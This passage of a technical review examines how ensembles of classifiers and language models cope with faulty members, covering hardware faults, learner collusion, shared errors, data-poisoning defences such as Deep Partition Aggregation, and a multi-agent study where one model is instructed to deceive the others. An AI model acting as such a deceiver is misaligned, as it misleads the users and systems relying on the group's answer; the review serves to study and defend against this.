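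Kovács and colleagues don't report accuracy by digit, although the fault concerns specific digits. For linear classifiers with the digits 1, 2 and 3 missing, 113 predictions changed for a net loss of 16 correct answers, so up to 64 pictures may have gone from right to wrong. If all of these were among the 3,177 pictures of a 1, 2 or 3, and all the gains were on other digits, accuracy on the missing digits fell by 2 points, about 12 times the reported loss.

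### Were the sound networks really different?

In 11 of the 20 combinations of design and missing digits, including all four for the design with 32 filters, the ensembles with a faulty member scored higher on average than the sound ones. Kovács and colleagues call such cases rare, though they were the majority, and attribute them to random variation and lucky guesses on an easy data set. Judging by their figures, another possible explanation is that the sound networks of each design were nearly identical.

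The zero switch rates mentioned earlier for the three designs without filters suggest that the members were nearly alike. In the other two designs, removing a sound member changed only about one prediction in 20,000. Separately trained linear classifiers can end up almost the same because their training loss has a single minimum that every run approaches. Networks with hidden layers normally differ more.

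The leave-one-out column has the same oddity. For the faulty ensembles, all 20 of its values match the accuracy-drop column with the sign reversed, so it gives no separate measure of each member's influence. Taken at face value, the values mean that in every case four sound members were as accurate as five, to within about a thousandth of a percentage point. Kovács and colleagues conclude that the smaller ensemble is just as strong. But identical members would also produce this result, as would a script that calculated one column from the other.

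The average accuracies are also suspiciously round. In 14 of the 15 rows for the designs without filters, the average over 100 ensembles is a whole number of correctly classified test pictures, such as 9,257 out of 10,000. If the 100 ensembles differed from one another, their average would appear as a whole number at the published table's precision in only about one row in ten.

According to the study, every network started from different random weights, but a fixed random seed could have made those weights the same by mistake. If that happened, the test measured how one network that contributes four-fifths of the ensemble's output fares against a faulty one that contributes a fifth. The margin arithmetic would still apply, but the 100 ensembles would amount to far fewer separate trials.

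Near-identical networks would also explain the higher scores. Averaging copies of one network corrects none of its mistakes, whereas a faulty network at least makes different predictions. For example, a network trained without any 4s can't misclassify a 9 as a 4, so it could correct that error in the others. Kovács and colleagues have published their trained networks and scripts, so comparing the weights would show whether the networks are nearly identical. The missing control, replacing the first member with another sound network, would also have revealed this, because swapping one copy for another wouldn't change the scores.

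### Damaged circuits in malware detectors

Hardware engineers have tested ensembles against harsher faults. *Silent Blindness* (Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran and colleagues, 2026) studied malware detectors built into computer chips. These classifiers flag programs that behave suspiciously, using the processor's performance counters, which count events inside the chip. The researchers simulated 453,174 faults and ran each faulty detector on 7,400 test cases. Some faults permanently locked one decision, such as an ensemble member's output, while others flipped a single bit in a stored number, such as a weight. A fault counted as critical if it lowered the share of malware detected by at least five percentage points.

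The study compared single detectors with two kinds of ten-member ensemble. In bagging, each member trains on its own random sample of the data and all votes count equally. AdaBoost trains members one after another, with more emphasis on the cases that earlier members got wrong, and gives more accurate members a larger vote. The table covers four of the detectors that read four counters and shows the percentage of faults that were critical for each.

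| Classifier | Alone | AdaBoost | Bagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 22.58% | 0.09% | 0% |
| Logistic regression | 24.00% | 8.89% | 0% |
| Decision stump | 35.29% | 21.79% | 0% |
| Hoeffding tree | 2.94% | 4.11% | 0% |

The worst fault in a single multilayer perceptron, a small neural network, reduced detection to zero, whereas no fault in the bagged version was critical. Most of the study's other classifiers are decision trees, rule lists or linear models. Across all types, bagging reduced the share of critical faults in 26 of 27 completed comparisons, and AdaBoost increased it in two.

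One switched vote can turn a 6 to 4 majority into a tie, so Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues overstate the case when they explain the zeros by saying that no single faulty member can move a majority of ten equal votes. The zeros mean that too few votes were this close for any tested fault to lower detection by five percentage points, and some individual predictions may still have changed. A detector can also tolerate faults and still perform poorly. The bagged perceptron's lowest detection rate under any tested fault was 63.6%, and no fault lowered its rate by five points, so the intact version must have detected less than 68.6% of the malware.

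Unequal votes explain AdaBoost's weaker results. A fault in a member with a large weight changes the vote total more, and a flipped bit can also increase the stored weight. The percentages probably make AdaBoost look more fault-tolerant than it is, because an ensemble of ten has more circuitry where faults can occur. If it has ten times as many possible fault locations as one member, the ten decision stumps have about six times as many critical locations as a single stump, even though a smaller percentage of their locations are critical.

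Many faults would go unnoticed in use. Among tree-based detectors, about 70% of faults changed both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. Confirming a 0.1-point change would take more than 70,000 cases with known answers, which a detector in the field doesn't have. The simulation altered a model of each detector's structure instead of a physical chip, so rates on real hardware may differ.

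### Road signs and a simulated car

In *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2025) used photographs of German road signs and three networks of different designs. Random changes to a network's weights reduced that network's own accuracy far more than the missing digits reduced the accuracy of the MNIST ensembles.

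| Network | Accuracy when sound | Accuracy when damaged |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.0% | 75.5% |
| ResNet50 | 92.1% | 77.2% |
| LeNet | 93.0% | 75.1% |

They then estimated how reliable the three networks' vote would be. The estimate is 0.977 with one network switched off and 0.882 with one damaged but still voting. They calculated these values from a formula for how often networks share errors, rather than by combining the networks' actual outputs. The comparison is also biased towards removal, because two remaining networks that disagree give no answer, and the formula doesn't count that as an error.

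The second estimate is too low even under the formula's own assumptions. If one of three networks is damaged, the majority can be wrong only when at least one of the two sound networks is wrong. Each sound network errs on 6.3% of pictures on average, and the estimate of 0.977 implies that both err on the same 2.3% of pictures. At least one of them therefore errs on 2 × 6.3 − 2.3 = 10.3%, so the reliability can't be below about 0.897. The formula also gives three damaged networks a reliability of 0.927, higher than it gives two sound networks and one damaged one, which makes little sense.

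The direction of the difference is still right. When both sound networks are wrong, the system errs or gives no answer whether or not the damaged one votes. When only one of them is wrong, the system gives no answer if the damaged network is removed, but if the damaged network stays and is also wrong, it creates a majority for the wrong answer.

The measured results from the driving simulator are for three networks. The car acts on a detection if at least two of the networks share it. Two detections count as the same if they have the same label and their outlines overlap closely.

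| Networks in the car | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| One, damaged | 9 of 10 for each of three networks |
| Two, one damaged | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |
| Three, one damaged | 0 of 10 and 0 of 10 |
| Three, two damaged | 5 of 10 and 7 of 10 |
| Three, all damaged | 8 of 10 |

A third network makes a large difference because the two sound ones can agree without the damaged one. Even with two of the three damaged, the first collision came at about frame 270 or 340 on average, compared with about frame 90 to 120 for a damaged network alone. These results are encouraging, but 20 runs without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true collision rate of up to 17%. Wen and colleagues also used a single route and only one damaged version of each network, so their runs are weak evidence about other roads or faults.

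### Detecting the faulty member

If software can identify a faulty member while the ensemble is running, it can leave that member out, so the fault has the same effect as removing the member. *NAPER* (Rajagede, Santriaji and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for flipped memory bits. The system averages the outputs of two networks with the same design but different weights, and stores the sum of each pair of corresponding weights. Before it uses a layer, it checks that the two networks' weights still add up to the stored sums. If they don't, it computes a checksum for each network's layer, a total that changes when a weight does, to find out which one is damaged. It then uses only the undamaged network's output while it restores the damaged weights by subtracting the undamaged ones from the stored sums.

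The ensemble loses some accuracy during the repair. On a set of pictures with 100 classes, two small networks together scored 64.3%, and one alone scored 57.1%. On an easier set with ten classes, the scores were 88.9% and 86.2%. Removing one network therefore lowers accuracy by about seven points on the harder task and less than three on the easier one, so here too the robustness result depends heavily on the task.

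Rajagede and colleagues compared this system with a fixed three-network ensemble that had no fault detection or repair. They randomly flipped between one in ten million and one in 100,000 of the stored bits, which is about 3 to 320 flips for a network with a million 32-bit weights. The fixed ensemble answered on time but lost accuracy as the flips accumulated. So an ensemble that survives one fault in a test may still fail after months of use if nobody repairs its members.

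The repair works only if the flips in any one layer affect just one of the two networks or just the stored sums. The checks also can't detect a fault that was present when the system first stored the weights. A digit classifier trained without any 0s would pass every check, as would two networks that had learned the same error from shared training data.

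## Checking whether one fault reaches several members

A combination rule can dilute one member's error only if the other members are sound and don't rely on the bad one. Shared data and shared designs can put the same fault into several members at once. Joint training can make members depend on each other, so that they may be accurate only as a group.

### Joint training and learner collusion

If one network always outputs y + 5 and another y − 5, where y is the true value, their mean is exact. If either network goes offline, the ensemble's error rises from 0 to 5. Even replacing the first network with one that always outputs exactly y moves the mean to y − 2.5. The errors of the networks that predicted 6 and 14 in an earlier example cancelled by luck, but joint training can systematically produce networks whose errors cancel. Jeffares and colleagues call this learner collusion, although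 each network only follows the slope of a loss it shares with the others.

To study the effect, they used a training objective with an adjustable weight β:

L_β = (1 − β) × (average of the members' losses) + β × (loss of the averaged output).

Setting β to 0 gives independent training, and setting it to 1 gives joint training. With squared error, the pair above has an average individual loss of 25 and an ensemble loss of 0, so the objective equals 25(1 − β). This penalty on the two offsets falls from 25 in independent training to 0 in joint training. With β above 1, the objective would keep falling as the two networks moved further apart, so 1 is the highest usable value.

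The corrections made during training suggest why the problem appears only near β = 1. For squared error, training pushes member j's output down in proportion to

(1 − β)(f_j − y) + β(mean − y).

The second term is the same for every member, so only the first can draw the members together. At β = 0.9, a tenth of that pull remains, which may still be enough to bring them together over a long training run. At β = 1, none remains, so members that have drifted apart can stay that way.

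Jeffares and colleagues tested this on four tabular datasets. They trained ensembles of 5 to 20 small networks with β rising from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They then dropped 20%, 40% or 60% of the members at random, 100 times for each model, and averaged the increase in squared error. Dropping members increased the error only slightly at most values of β, but the error rose sharply as β approached 1.

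They also found that the members' spread around their mean grew steeply near β = 1, often to well above the ensemble's own squared error. This is weaker corroboration than it seems, because for squared error and a plain average the two results measure the same thing. If k of M members remain after a random removal, the expected squared error rises by exactly

V(M − k)/[k(M − 1)],

where V is the members' variance around the full mean. In an ensemble of ten, losing one member adds V/81 on average and losing six adds V/6. An operator can therefore skip the random removals and compare V with the ensemble's squared error. If V is ten times as large, losing six of the ten members multiplies the error by about 2.7.

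In a separate test, Jeffares and colleagues looked for constant offsets like the +5 and −5. They calculated the average difference between each member's predictions and the ensemble's, then subtracted it from that member's output. This typically removed about half of the spread at β = 1. The offsets add up to zero, so subtracting them leaves the full ensemble's predictions unchanged. The subtraction could therefore serve as a partial repair, since halving V also halves the average harm from removing a member.

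Joint training also lowered accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, five independently trained networks of the ResNet-18 design reached 68.10%, compared with 62.74% for five jointly trained ones. Joint training did worse with all eight designs tested, by 4.2 to 13.6 percentage points.

### Disagreement about the cause

Jeffares and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to overfitting. They argue that the members' offsets cancel on the training data but not on new inputs. Two later papers dispute this. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026), on decoding speech from brain signals, points out that moving two members apart raises their individual losses by exactly as much as it raises their diversity, so the joint loss doesn't change. The paper suggests that the lower accuracy comes from the particular networks and tasks, and reports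 good results from a related method that averages scores during training.

The objection is correct that the loss doesn't reward offsets, but the loss may still leave them uncorrected. The objection is more relevant to why accuracy fell than to whether the members came to depend on one another, which the removal test measured directly.

*Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures* (2026) instead attributes the problem to the joint loss being hard to minimise, because one averaged prediction can be divided among the members in many ways. In its experiments, minimising the joint loss directly gave worse results on the training data than using an objective partway between independent and joint training. Overfitting can't explain this, because an overfitted model does well on its training data.

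Joint training sometimes works better than independent training. In *A Distributional Optimisation Perspective on Combining Models in Deep Learning* (2026), ten small jointly trained models beat ten independent ones on handwritten digits and on an artificial task with spiral-shaped classes. The best joint ensembles roughly matched a single larger network. Such an ensemble may behave like one network split into ten parts, so one member may not be able to stand in for another that fails.

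Another variant trains the members for different jobs. *Joint End-to-End Training of Weighted BP Decoder Ensembles* (2026) compares ways to train decoders, which correct errors in transmitted messages. Of the learned methods it compared, the fewest messages failed when training used the training loss of whichever member did best. This probably encourages members to specialize, so removing one could leave some messages that no remaining member can decode.

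Nobody has settled the cause, but the check is the same in every case. Anyone who trains members together should remove them at random, both one at a time and in groups, before relying on any of them as a backup.

### Faulty data that every member learns from

Independently trained members usually still share their training data, which may be faulty. In *Understanding the Resilience of Neural Network Ensembles against Faulty Training Data* (2021), Chan, Narayanan and colleagues trained seven networks of different designs on the same damaged data and combined them by majority vote. They damaged the data by randomly repeating, deleting or mislabelling training examples. The table shows the ensemble's accuracy, with the best single network's in brackets.

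| Fault in the training data | Handwritten digits | Small photographs, ten classes | Road signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% (99.0%) | 90.3% (92.8%) | 92.4% (94.7%) |
| 30% repeated | 98.8% (99.0%) | 86.9% (84.6%) | 92.0% (93.2%) |
| 30% deleted | 98.7% (97.1%) | 82.0% (79.4%) | 88.3% (86.4%) |
| 30% mislabelled | 97.6% (95.3%) | 79.9% (72.7%) | 91.6% (89.0%) |

The best single network beat the vote on all three tasks when the data was clean, but the vote won on all three when 30% of the labels were wrong. On the small photographs, the wrong labels lowered the vote's score by about 10 points, half as much as they lowered the best single network's. Deleting 30% of the road-sign pictures did more harm than mislabelling 30%, which is odd because a mislabelled picture should be no more useful than a missing one. The smaller data set may also have meant fewer training steps, which could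 explain the difference.

Voting helped because the networks didn't all make the same mistakes. In an example from Chan and colleagues, four of the seven networks recognised a 70 km/h speed-limit sign when 30% of the labels were wrong. When 50% were wrong, only three did, but the other four each gave a different wrong answer. Picking the class with the most votes would still give the right answer, by three votes to one, while requiring more than half of the votes would give no answer, and the system could alert the driver.

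Disagreement among the networks was also a useful warning that the ensemble might be wrong. Chan and colleagues scored disagreement from 0, when all seven networks agree, towards 1 as their answers spread over more classes. On the small photographs with 30% of the labels wrong, the score averaged 0.31 when the ensemble was right and 0.50 when it was wrong. In *Harnessing Explainability to Improve ML Ensemble Resilience*, Chan, Gujarati and colleagues (2024) likewise say that ensembles are resilient when their members behave independently.

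Random labels are a mild fault, however, because the errors are spread across all the classes, while real mistakes often repeat the same confusion. In *D-semble*, Chan, Gujarati and colleagues (2025) estimated which classes people had confused in the small-photograph data, then added errors in the same pattern until 30% of the labels were wrong, with a severe effect on pictures of cats.

| How the 30% of wrong labels arise | Cats labelled "cat" | Cats labelled "dog" |
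|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all classes | 3,497 | 167 |
| In the observed pattern | 1,724 | 1,652 |

In the first case, a network that follows the most common label learns to recognise cats. In the second, the data barely favour the right answer, so there is little reason to expect seven networks to make different mistakes.

The choice of members matters a lot when training data are mislabelled. Chan and colleagues formed all 35 possible ensembles of three from seven designs and trained them on mislabelled photographs. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class. The gap between the best and worst ensembles was 0.16 when 10% of the labels were wrong and grew to 0.47 as the errors increased. They also developed a search method that selects members for disagreement as well as performance, and its ensembles were on average 28% more resilient than randomly chosen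 ones. The study excludes deliberate faults and faults confined to certain classes, so it provides little evidence about a gap like the missing digits.

Faulty labels are common enough for this to matter in practice. D-semble lists published estimates that 5.8% of examples are faulty in ImageNet, 20% in a set of chest X-rays and 70% in one set of driving data.

### Language models that make the same mistake

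Models from different companies can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |
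| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

If two of three models are wrong on a Helm question and pick their wrong answers at random, they would outvote the correct model a third of the time. At the measured average rate of agreement between wrong models, they would do so about 60% of the time.

Pairs of models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim, Garg and colleagues allowed for those factors. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

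Using random guessing as the baseline probably exaggerates the problem, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Errors in the answer key would also exaggerate it, since two models that gave the truly correct answer would count as making the same mistake. Accurate models make fewer genuine errors, so errors in the key would make up a larger share of their recorded mistakes. This could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared mistakes.

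*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured errors in forecasts instead. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the variance formula for correlated members, averaging three equally accurate models with a correlation of 0.77 reduces the error variance by only 15%, rather than the 53% expected with a correlation of 0.2.

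Part of this correlation is unavoidable. Two perfect forecasters would both give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, so their errors would be identical on every toss. The paper's comparison with people also uses figures from other work, where the questions may have been more predictable. The correlation means that averaging these models gains little, but it doesn't measure how much of their error comes from a shared flaw that better training could remove.

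### Why leave-one-out analysis misses a shared error

Suppose the true value is 10 and three members predict 12.9, 13.0 and 13.1. Their mean is 13, so the squared error is 9. Removing any one member moves the mean by at most 0.05.

| Member removed | Mean of the rest | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|
| 12.9 | 13.05 | +0.30 |
| 13.0 | 13.00 | 0.00 |
| 13.1 | 12.95 | −0.30 |

The scores average 0.002, which looks like the result of a healthy ensemble of similar networks. The average would be the same if the members predicted 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1, because it depends only on the spread of their predictions. The individual scores do change, but they misleadingly make one member look helpful and another harmful, although all three are wrong by about 3.

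Under majority voting, a shared error is even harder to see. If every member misreads a picture in the same way, the vote is unanimous before and after any removal, so the leave-one-out score and the switch rate are both zero and the lead is as large as it can be. The crash-simulation ensemble had the same weakness. Its nine good networks agreed closely, but the correct values were usually outside the narrow band around their predictions.

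To find an error that members share, an analyst needs information from outside the ensemble, such as correct labels. The analyst can then count the inputs on which both members of each pair are wrong. If two classifiers each err on 10% of inputs and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on about 1%. A rate of 6% would suggest either a common flaw or inputs that are hard for any model, and the analyst would have to look at the inputs to tell which. It also helps to count how often the two give the same wrong answer, as Kim, Garg and colleagues did.

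The known answers must come from a different source than the training labels. If the same people labelled both sets and called a certain breed of dog a cat, the check would count that mistake as correct in every member that learned it.

When reliable answers are scarce, it can help to compare the ensemble with a network that has a different design and was trained on separately collected data. If that network disagrees with a unanimous ensemble, someone should check the input by hand. The disagreement doesn't prove the ensemble wrong, but it can flag an input that removing members would not, because the remaining members would still agree.

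### How far one bad training example reaches

The way members receive their training data determines how many of them a single bad example can affect.

| Training data for each member | Share of members that see a given example | Share of the examples each member sees |
|---|---|---|
| The full data set | 100% | 100% |
| A bootstrap sample of the same size | About 63% | About 63% |
| One of k separate parts | 1/k | 1/k |

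Bagging trains each ensemble member on a bootstrap sample. A bootstrap sample from n examples misses a given example with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches 1/e, or 36.8%, as n grows. For large n, the example therefore has about a 63.2% chance of reaching each member, and a 74% chance of reaching at least three members in an ensemble of five. Bagging thus offers limited protection from a bad example unless the ensemble's lead is large.

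A member can see an example without learning anything harmful from it, so these shares are upper limits on the example's influence. Sharing less data between members also has a drawback. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) warns that deep networks are sensitive to the amount of training data and that bagging weakens them considerably. Splitting the data into separate parts leaves each member with even less data.

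### Deep Partition Aggregation

Training each member on a separate part of the data allows a guarantee that the other two designs don't provide in general. Levine and Feizi (2020) developed this guarantee in *Deep Partition Aggregation* to defend against data poisoning, in which an attacker inserts, deletes or alters training examples to change the classifier's answers.

The method assigns each example to one of k parts by a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the example into a number. For pictures, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide the sum by k and use the remainder as the part's number. Each picture's part therefore depends only on that picture. If they had cut the list of pictures into k equal pieces, one inserted picture could push others across the boundaries and change many parts.

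One defense against tampered training data splits the data into parts, trains one network on each part, and combines the networks by majority vote. Training must be repeatable, so that a network whose data haven't changed comes out identical every time. The method therefore sorts each part's examples and uses the part's number as the random seed. Otherwise, retraining could change every member even if the attacker had altered only one part.

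The guarantee then follows from the lead. Inserting or deleting one example changes one part and hence at most one member. One switched vote lowers the lead L by at most 2, so after r insertions or deletions the lead is at least L − 2r. The winner is safe as long as

r ≤ floor(L/2)

if it wins ties, or r ≤ floor((L − 1)/2) if the runner-up does. Levine and Feizi settle ties in favour of the class with the lower number and apply the same calculation to every rival class.

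For example, if 250 members cast 150 votes for A, 90 for B and 10 for C, A leads by 60. If A wins ties, the prediction is safe from any 30 insertions or deletions. It is safe from only 15 alterations, because altering a picture can move it to a different part, so each alteration counts as a deletion and an insertion and can affect two members.

The operator can apply the result to the training set at hand, which may already contain bad examples, without having a clean copy. If that set differs from the clean one by at most r insertions and deletions, an ensemble trained on the clean set would have given the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, because the guarantee covers only whether those insertions and deletions changed it.

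In 2020, Levine and Feizi reported what they believed were the first guarantees of this kind. The table shows how many changes at least half of the test pictures were certain to survive.

| Task | Inserted or deleted pictures | Changed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | More than 500 | More than 600 |
| Small photographs, ten classes | 9 | More than 300 |
| Road signs | 20 | 176 |

The second column comes from a variant that protects only against changed labels. It assumes the pictures are unaltered, so every member can learn from all of them without labels while using only the labels in its own part. The hash also does not depend on the label, so one changed label affects one member instead of two.

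The general guarantee limits how much data each member can learn from. For digits, surviving more than 500 insertions requires a lead of more than 1,000 votes and therefore more than 1,000 members. The training set has 60,000 pictures, so each member learned from fewer than 60 on average. Digits are easy enough to learn from so few pictures, but photographs need more data per member, which probably explains why the guarantee for photographs covers only nine changes.

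The method limits the effect of a small number of bad examples, but not of a fault that runs through the whole data set. With 1,000 parts and 60,000 examples, 600 bad examples scattered at random would reach about 45% of the parts. If 30% of the examples were bad, as in the British Columbia experiments, each part would contain about 18 bad examples. The method also requires that the members share nothing else that depends on the data. If they all start from the same previously trained network, a bad example in that network's training data can affect every member.

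Several methods build on this design. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) cuts the data into smaller parts and uses each part in several members. One bad example can then reach several members, but there are also more members, and an attacker can no longer target them one by one. Each bad example reaches a fixed group, and some members of that group may already have voted against the winner. Corrupting those members takes no votes from the winner, so the calculation can often guarantee safety against more changes.

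*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) gives a conjectured limit on how many bad training examples any defence can tolerate. If a task takes n clean examples to learn, the limit for a training set of N examples is roughly proportional to N/n. Splitting the data into N/n parts gives each member just enough to learn from, and a majority vote then stays correct as long as fewer than half of the members are bad. If the conjecture is true and the members learn as efficiently as possible, both partition methods come within a constant factor of the limit. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) also describes versions based on bagging, whose guarantees are probabilistic because the samples are random.

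### Removing a training example and removing a member

Statisticians use "stability" for a related property, how little a trained model's output changes when its training data change slightly. Deleting a training example differs from removing a member, but the two are connected in a bagged ensemble. Members that were not trained on the example remain valid after its deletion, while the others would need new samples. In a large ensemble, the analyst can estimate the effect of the deletion by averaging only the members that were not trained on the example. If each member trains on half of the data, this means dropping about half of the ensemble at once.

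Barber and Samworth (2026), in *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*, give a limit on the effect for any learning method with outputs between 0 and 1. Let n be the number of training examples and p the chance that a member's sample contains a given example. If the ensemble averages over all possible samples, then

average squared change after deleting one example ≤ p/[4(n − 1)(1 − p)].

With 10,000 examples and members each trained on half of them, the limit is 0.000025, which means a typical change of at most 0.005. Soloff and colleagues established this case earlier, and Barber and Samworth derive it from a general theorem that also covers other changes to the data.

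This limit is an average over all the examples that might be removed, so a single influential example could still change the output by as much as p, which is 0.5 here. Deep Partition Aggregation limits the effect of even the worst example, but only for the winning class, and each member must train on a much smaller set.

For corrupted values instead of deleted ones, Barber and Samworth average over many copies of the data with random noise added. If all values lie between −B and B, s of the n values are corrupted, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the average squared change is at most

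s(exp(4B²s/σ²) − 1)/(4n).

With n = 1,000, B = 1 and σ = 2, the limit is 0.0004 for one corrupted value and 55 for ten. A limit of 55 guarantees nothing because a squared change can't exceed 1. More noise would restore the guarantee but also hide more of the real information in the data.

The limit for deleted examples assumes an unlimited number of members, and real ensembles can fall well short of it. In *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026) trained classifiers to infer causes of death from interviews with relatives. They built ensembles of 500 members, each trained on half of the 6,115 training cases. They mainly measured the share of retrainings that changed a prediction, averaged over the test cases.

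| Change to the training data | Single decision tree | Ensemble of 500 trees |
|---|---|---|
| One case left out | 0.002 | 0.013 |
| A new bootstrap sample | 0.317 | 0.125 |

The ensemble helped greatly against the large change but made predictions less stable against the small one. Edelhertz and colleagues attribute this to the random choice of samples, and a rough calculation supports them. If each member outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, the average of 500 members has a standard deviation of 0.022, whereas the theoretical limit on the typical change for 6,115 cases is only 0.006. Reducing the random variation to that level would take about 6,100 members.

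Even the small change clearly helped classifiers that were already unstable. An ensemble of small neural networks was about as stable when each member saw 95% of the cases as when each saw 50%. The theoretical limit on the squared change is 19 times looser at 95% than at 50%, so it can be far too pessimistic for a particular network.

None of these figures measures the effect of a member failing. Removing one of 500 members can move an averaged probability by at most 1/500, whether or not the training data are sound. In an ensemble of five the limit is 1/5, even if deleting any one training example has only a small effect.

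## Testing ensembles of language models that read each other's answers

In some ensembles of language models, the members read each other's text before the ensemble answers. A faulty member can then change the answers of every member that reads its text, not just its own vote, so the limits that hold under voting, such as 1/M, no longer apply.

A member's influence in such an exchange may have little to do with its accuracy. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* describes three models that discuss pictures of crops. Whenever a model changed its diagnosis, the researchers recorded which other model's reasoning it cited. Qwen-VL cited Grok-4.20's reasoning for 324 changes, though Grok-4.20 was among the less accurate models. Grok-4.20 revised its own diagnosis in only 1.3% of cases. These counts rely on the models' explanations of their own changes,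 which may be unreliable.

### One deceptive model among seven

A mixture of agents arranges language models in layers. In *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) tested seven models in a 3-3-1 arrangement. Three models answer a question separately. Three more each read all three answers and write their own. A final model reads the second three answers and writes the one the user sees. It combines them without a fixed formula, so it may weigh all three equally or follow just one.

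Wolf and colleagues first tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 open-ended questions. A judge model compares each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4, and the length-controlled win rate is the share of comparisons won after correcting for the judge's preference for long answers. With Llama-3.1-70B as the final model, the honest group had a win rate of 49.2%, compared with 38.1% for that model alone. When the researchers instructed one second-layer model to mislead the others, the rate fell to 37.9%, which eliminated the group's advantage.

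The deceiver in that test was Llama-3.1-405B, the largest model in the group. With other models in the same position, the fall was smaller.

| Model that turns deceptive | Win rate when it is honest | Win rate when it deceives | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.5% | 39.5% | 7.0 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 48.3% | 43.8% | 4.5 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 49.2% | 37.9% | 11.3 |

Of the three models used as deceivers, the largest did the most harm, but the smallest did more than the middle one. With standard errors of about 1.5 points on each rate, three models are too few to establish the trend Wolf and colleagues conclude exists, that stronger deceivers do more harm.

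The second test used 500 hard reading-comprehension questions with four options each. The final model saw the question but not the passage, so it had to rely on hints from the others. The researchers told the honest models the correct answer and asked them to hint at it without naming it. The deceiver argued for a wrong answer and against the right one. In the most severe case Wolf and colleagues found, every model except the final one saw only part of the passage, and the deceiver, in the second layer, ignored the other models' hints.

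In that case, Mixtral-8x22B as the final model answered 92.8% of questions correctly with an honest group, 44.3% with one deceiver, and 37.9% without any hints. The study's abstract gives the fall as 48.5%, but it is 48.5 percentage points, or about 52% of the original accuracy. The honest-group figure is also uncertain, because the study's detailed results list it as 97.2%, which would make the fall 52.9 points.

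These conditions favoured the deceiver, because the final model had no way to check a claim against the passage. If the three second-layer models had voted instead, the two honest ones would have outvoted the deceiver on every question, since they already knew the answer. The experiment therefore measures how easily one text can mislead an uninformed reader, more than how a group of models performs when its members have to solve the problem themselves. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) found a similar weakness in a later set of models. Five final models repeated a corrupted member's error in 751 of 757 trials, although they almost never made such errors on their own.

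In the most severe case, removing the deceiver's text raised accuracy from 44.3% to 89.4%, even though this also removed its part of the passage. Accuracy was 92.8% when every member was honest, so an analyst who only removed this member would measure a loss of 3.4 points, whereas replacing it with a deceiver lowers accuracy by 48.5 points. The 89.4% figure needs some caution, because accuracy was 96.4% after removing a milder deceiver that argued for a wrong answer but not against the right one. The same honest models remained in both cases, so the two results should be nearly equal. They differ by more than chance would explain, so the runs probably differed in some other way too.

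### The final model, the deceiver's position and the divided passage

The most severe case combined several conditions, which the table adds one at a time. Every case in the table has one deceiver in the second layer that also argues against the right answer.

| Condition added | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B is the final model and the other models see the whole passage | 87.8% |
| Each of the other models sees only part of the passage | 80.2% |
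| The deceiver ignores the others' hints | 68.5% |
| Mixtral-8x22B becomes the final model | 44.3% |

Dividing the passage hardly affected the honest group, which scored 97.4% with the whole passage and 97.2% with parts of it. But it made the deceiver more effective, probably because no honest model had all the evidence against the false claim. The choice of final model mattered most, with Mixtral losing 24 points more than Llama in otherwise identical conditions.

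A larger final model helped on the reading task, but hardly at all on AlpacaEval.

| Final model | Reading, honest group | Reading, one deceiver | AlpacaEval, honest group | AlpacaEval, one deceiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 71.8% | 44.3% | 38.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.4% | 87.8% | 48.3% | 43.8% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 99.0% | 91.8% | 49.5% | 45.0% |

Wolf and colleagues tested whether the position of three deceivers mattered by placing them all in either the first or the second layer, with the whole passage available and Llama-3.1-70B as the final model. Accuracy was 23.2% with the deceivers in the first layer and 64.2% with them in the second, where they read honest hints from the first. The honest text evidently made the second-layer deceivers less convincing, since accuracy fell to 9.0% when they ignored it.

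Most surprisingly, the final model scored below the 25% expected from random guessing when the deceivers were in the first layer, even though three honest models that had the passage and the correct answer stood between it and the deceivers. The deceivers' arguments presumably carried over into the honest models' hints. Testing only the members closest to the final answer can therefore miss serious weaknesses.

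### Defences for a mixture of agents

Wolf and colleagues tested four defences that don't require knowing which member is faulty. The first has the final model answer once for every non-empty subset of the second-layer texts, then takes the most common answer. The second also produces an answer for each subset, but sorts these answers into two clusters by similarity, discards the smaller one and gives the rest to the final model. The third clusters the second-layer texts themselves and discards the smaller cluster. The fourth gives the final model all the texts, along with the cluster each belongs to.

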